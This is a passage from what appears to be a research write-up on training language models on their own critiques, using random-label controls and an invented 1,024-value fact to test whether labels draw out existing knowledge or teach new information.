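The researchers would then train separate copies of the model on its own critiques, filtered with correct labels, random labels or the model's own verdicts. Another copy would learn from critiques that name the faults. The random labels are needed as a control because practice alone can raise scores. In Song and colleagues' experiments, two models gained more in the first round than their filtering could explain, because they had learned to give answers in the required format. If labels mostly draw out existing knowledge, correct labels should help most with faults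 that the model could already name or detect. On faults it showed no sign of knowing, the model should improve mainly when trained on critiques that name them.

An invented fact would give a cleaner test. Suppose a fictional machine needs servicing after a set number of hours, which is one of 1,024 equally likely values. A single critique could state the number. Identifying it from preference labels would take at least 10 pairs, because each label gives at most one bit and log₂ 1,024 is 10. Ten would be enough only if the pairs were well chosen and the model inferred that the labels depended on the number. A model training on its own verdicts should do no better than chance at identifying it, however many rounds it completes. If it did better, the prompts or answers must have revealed the number.
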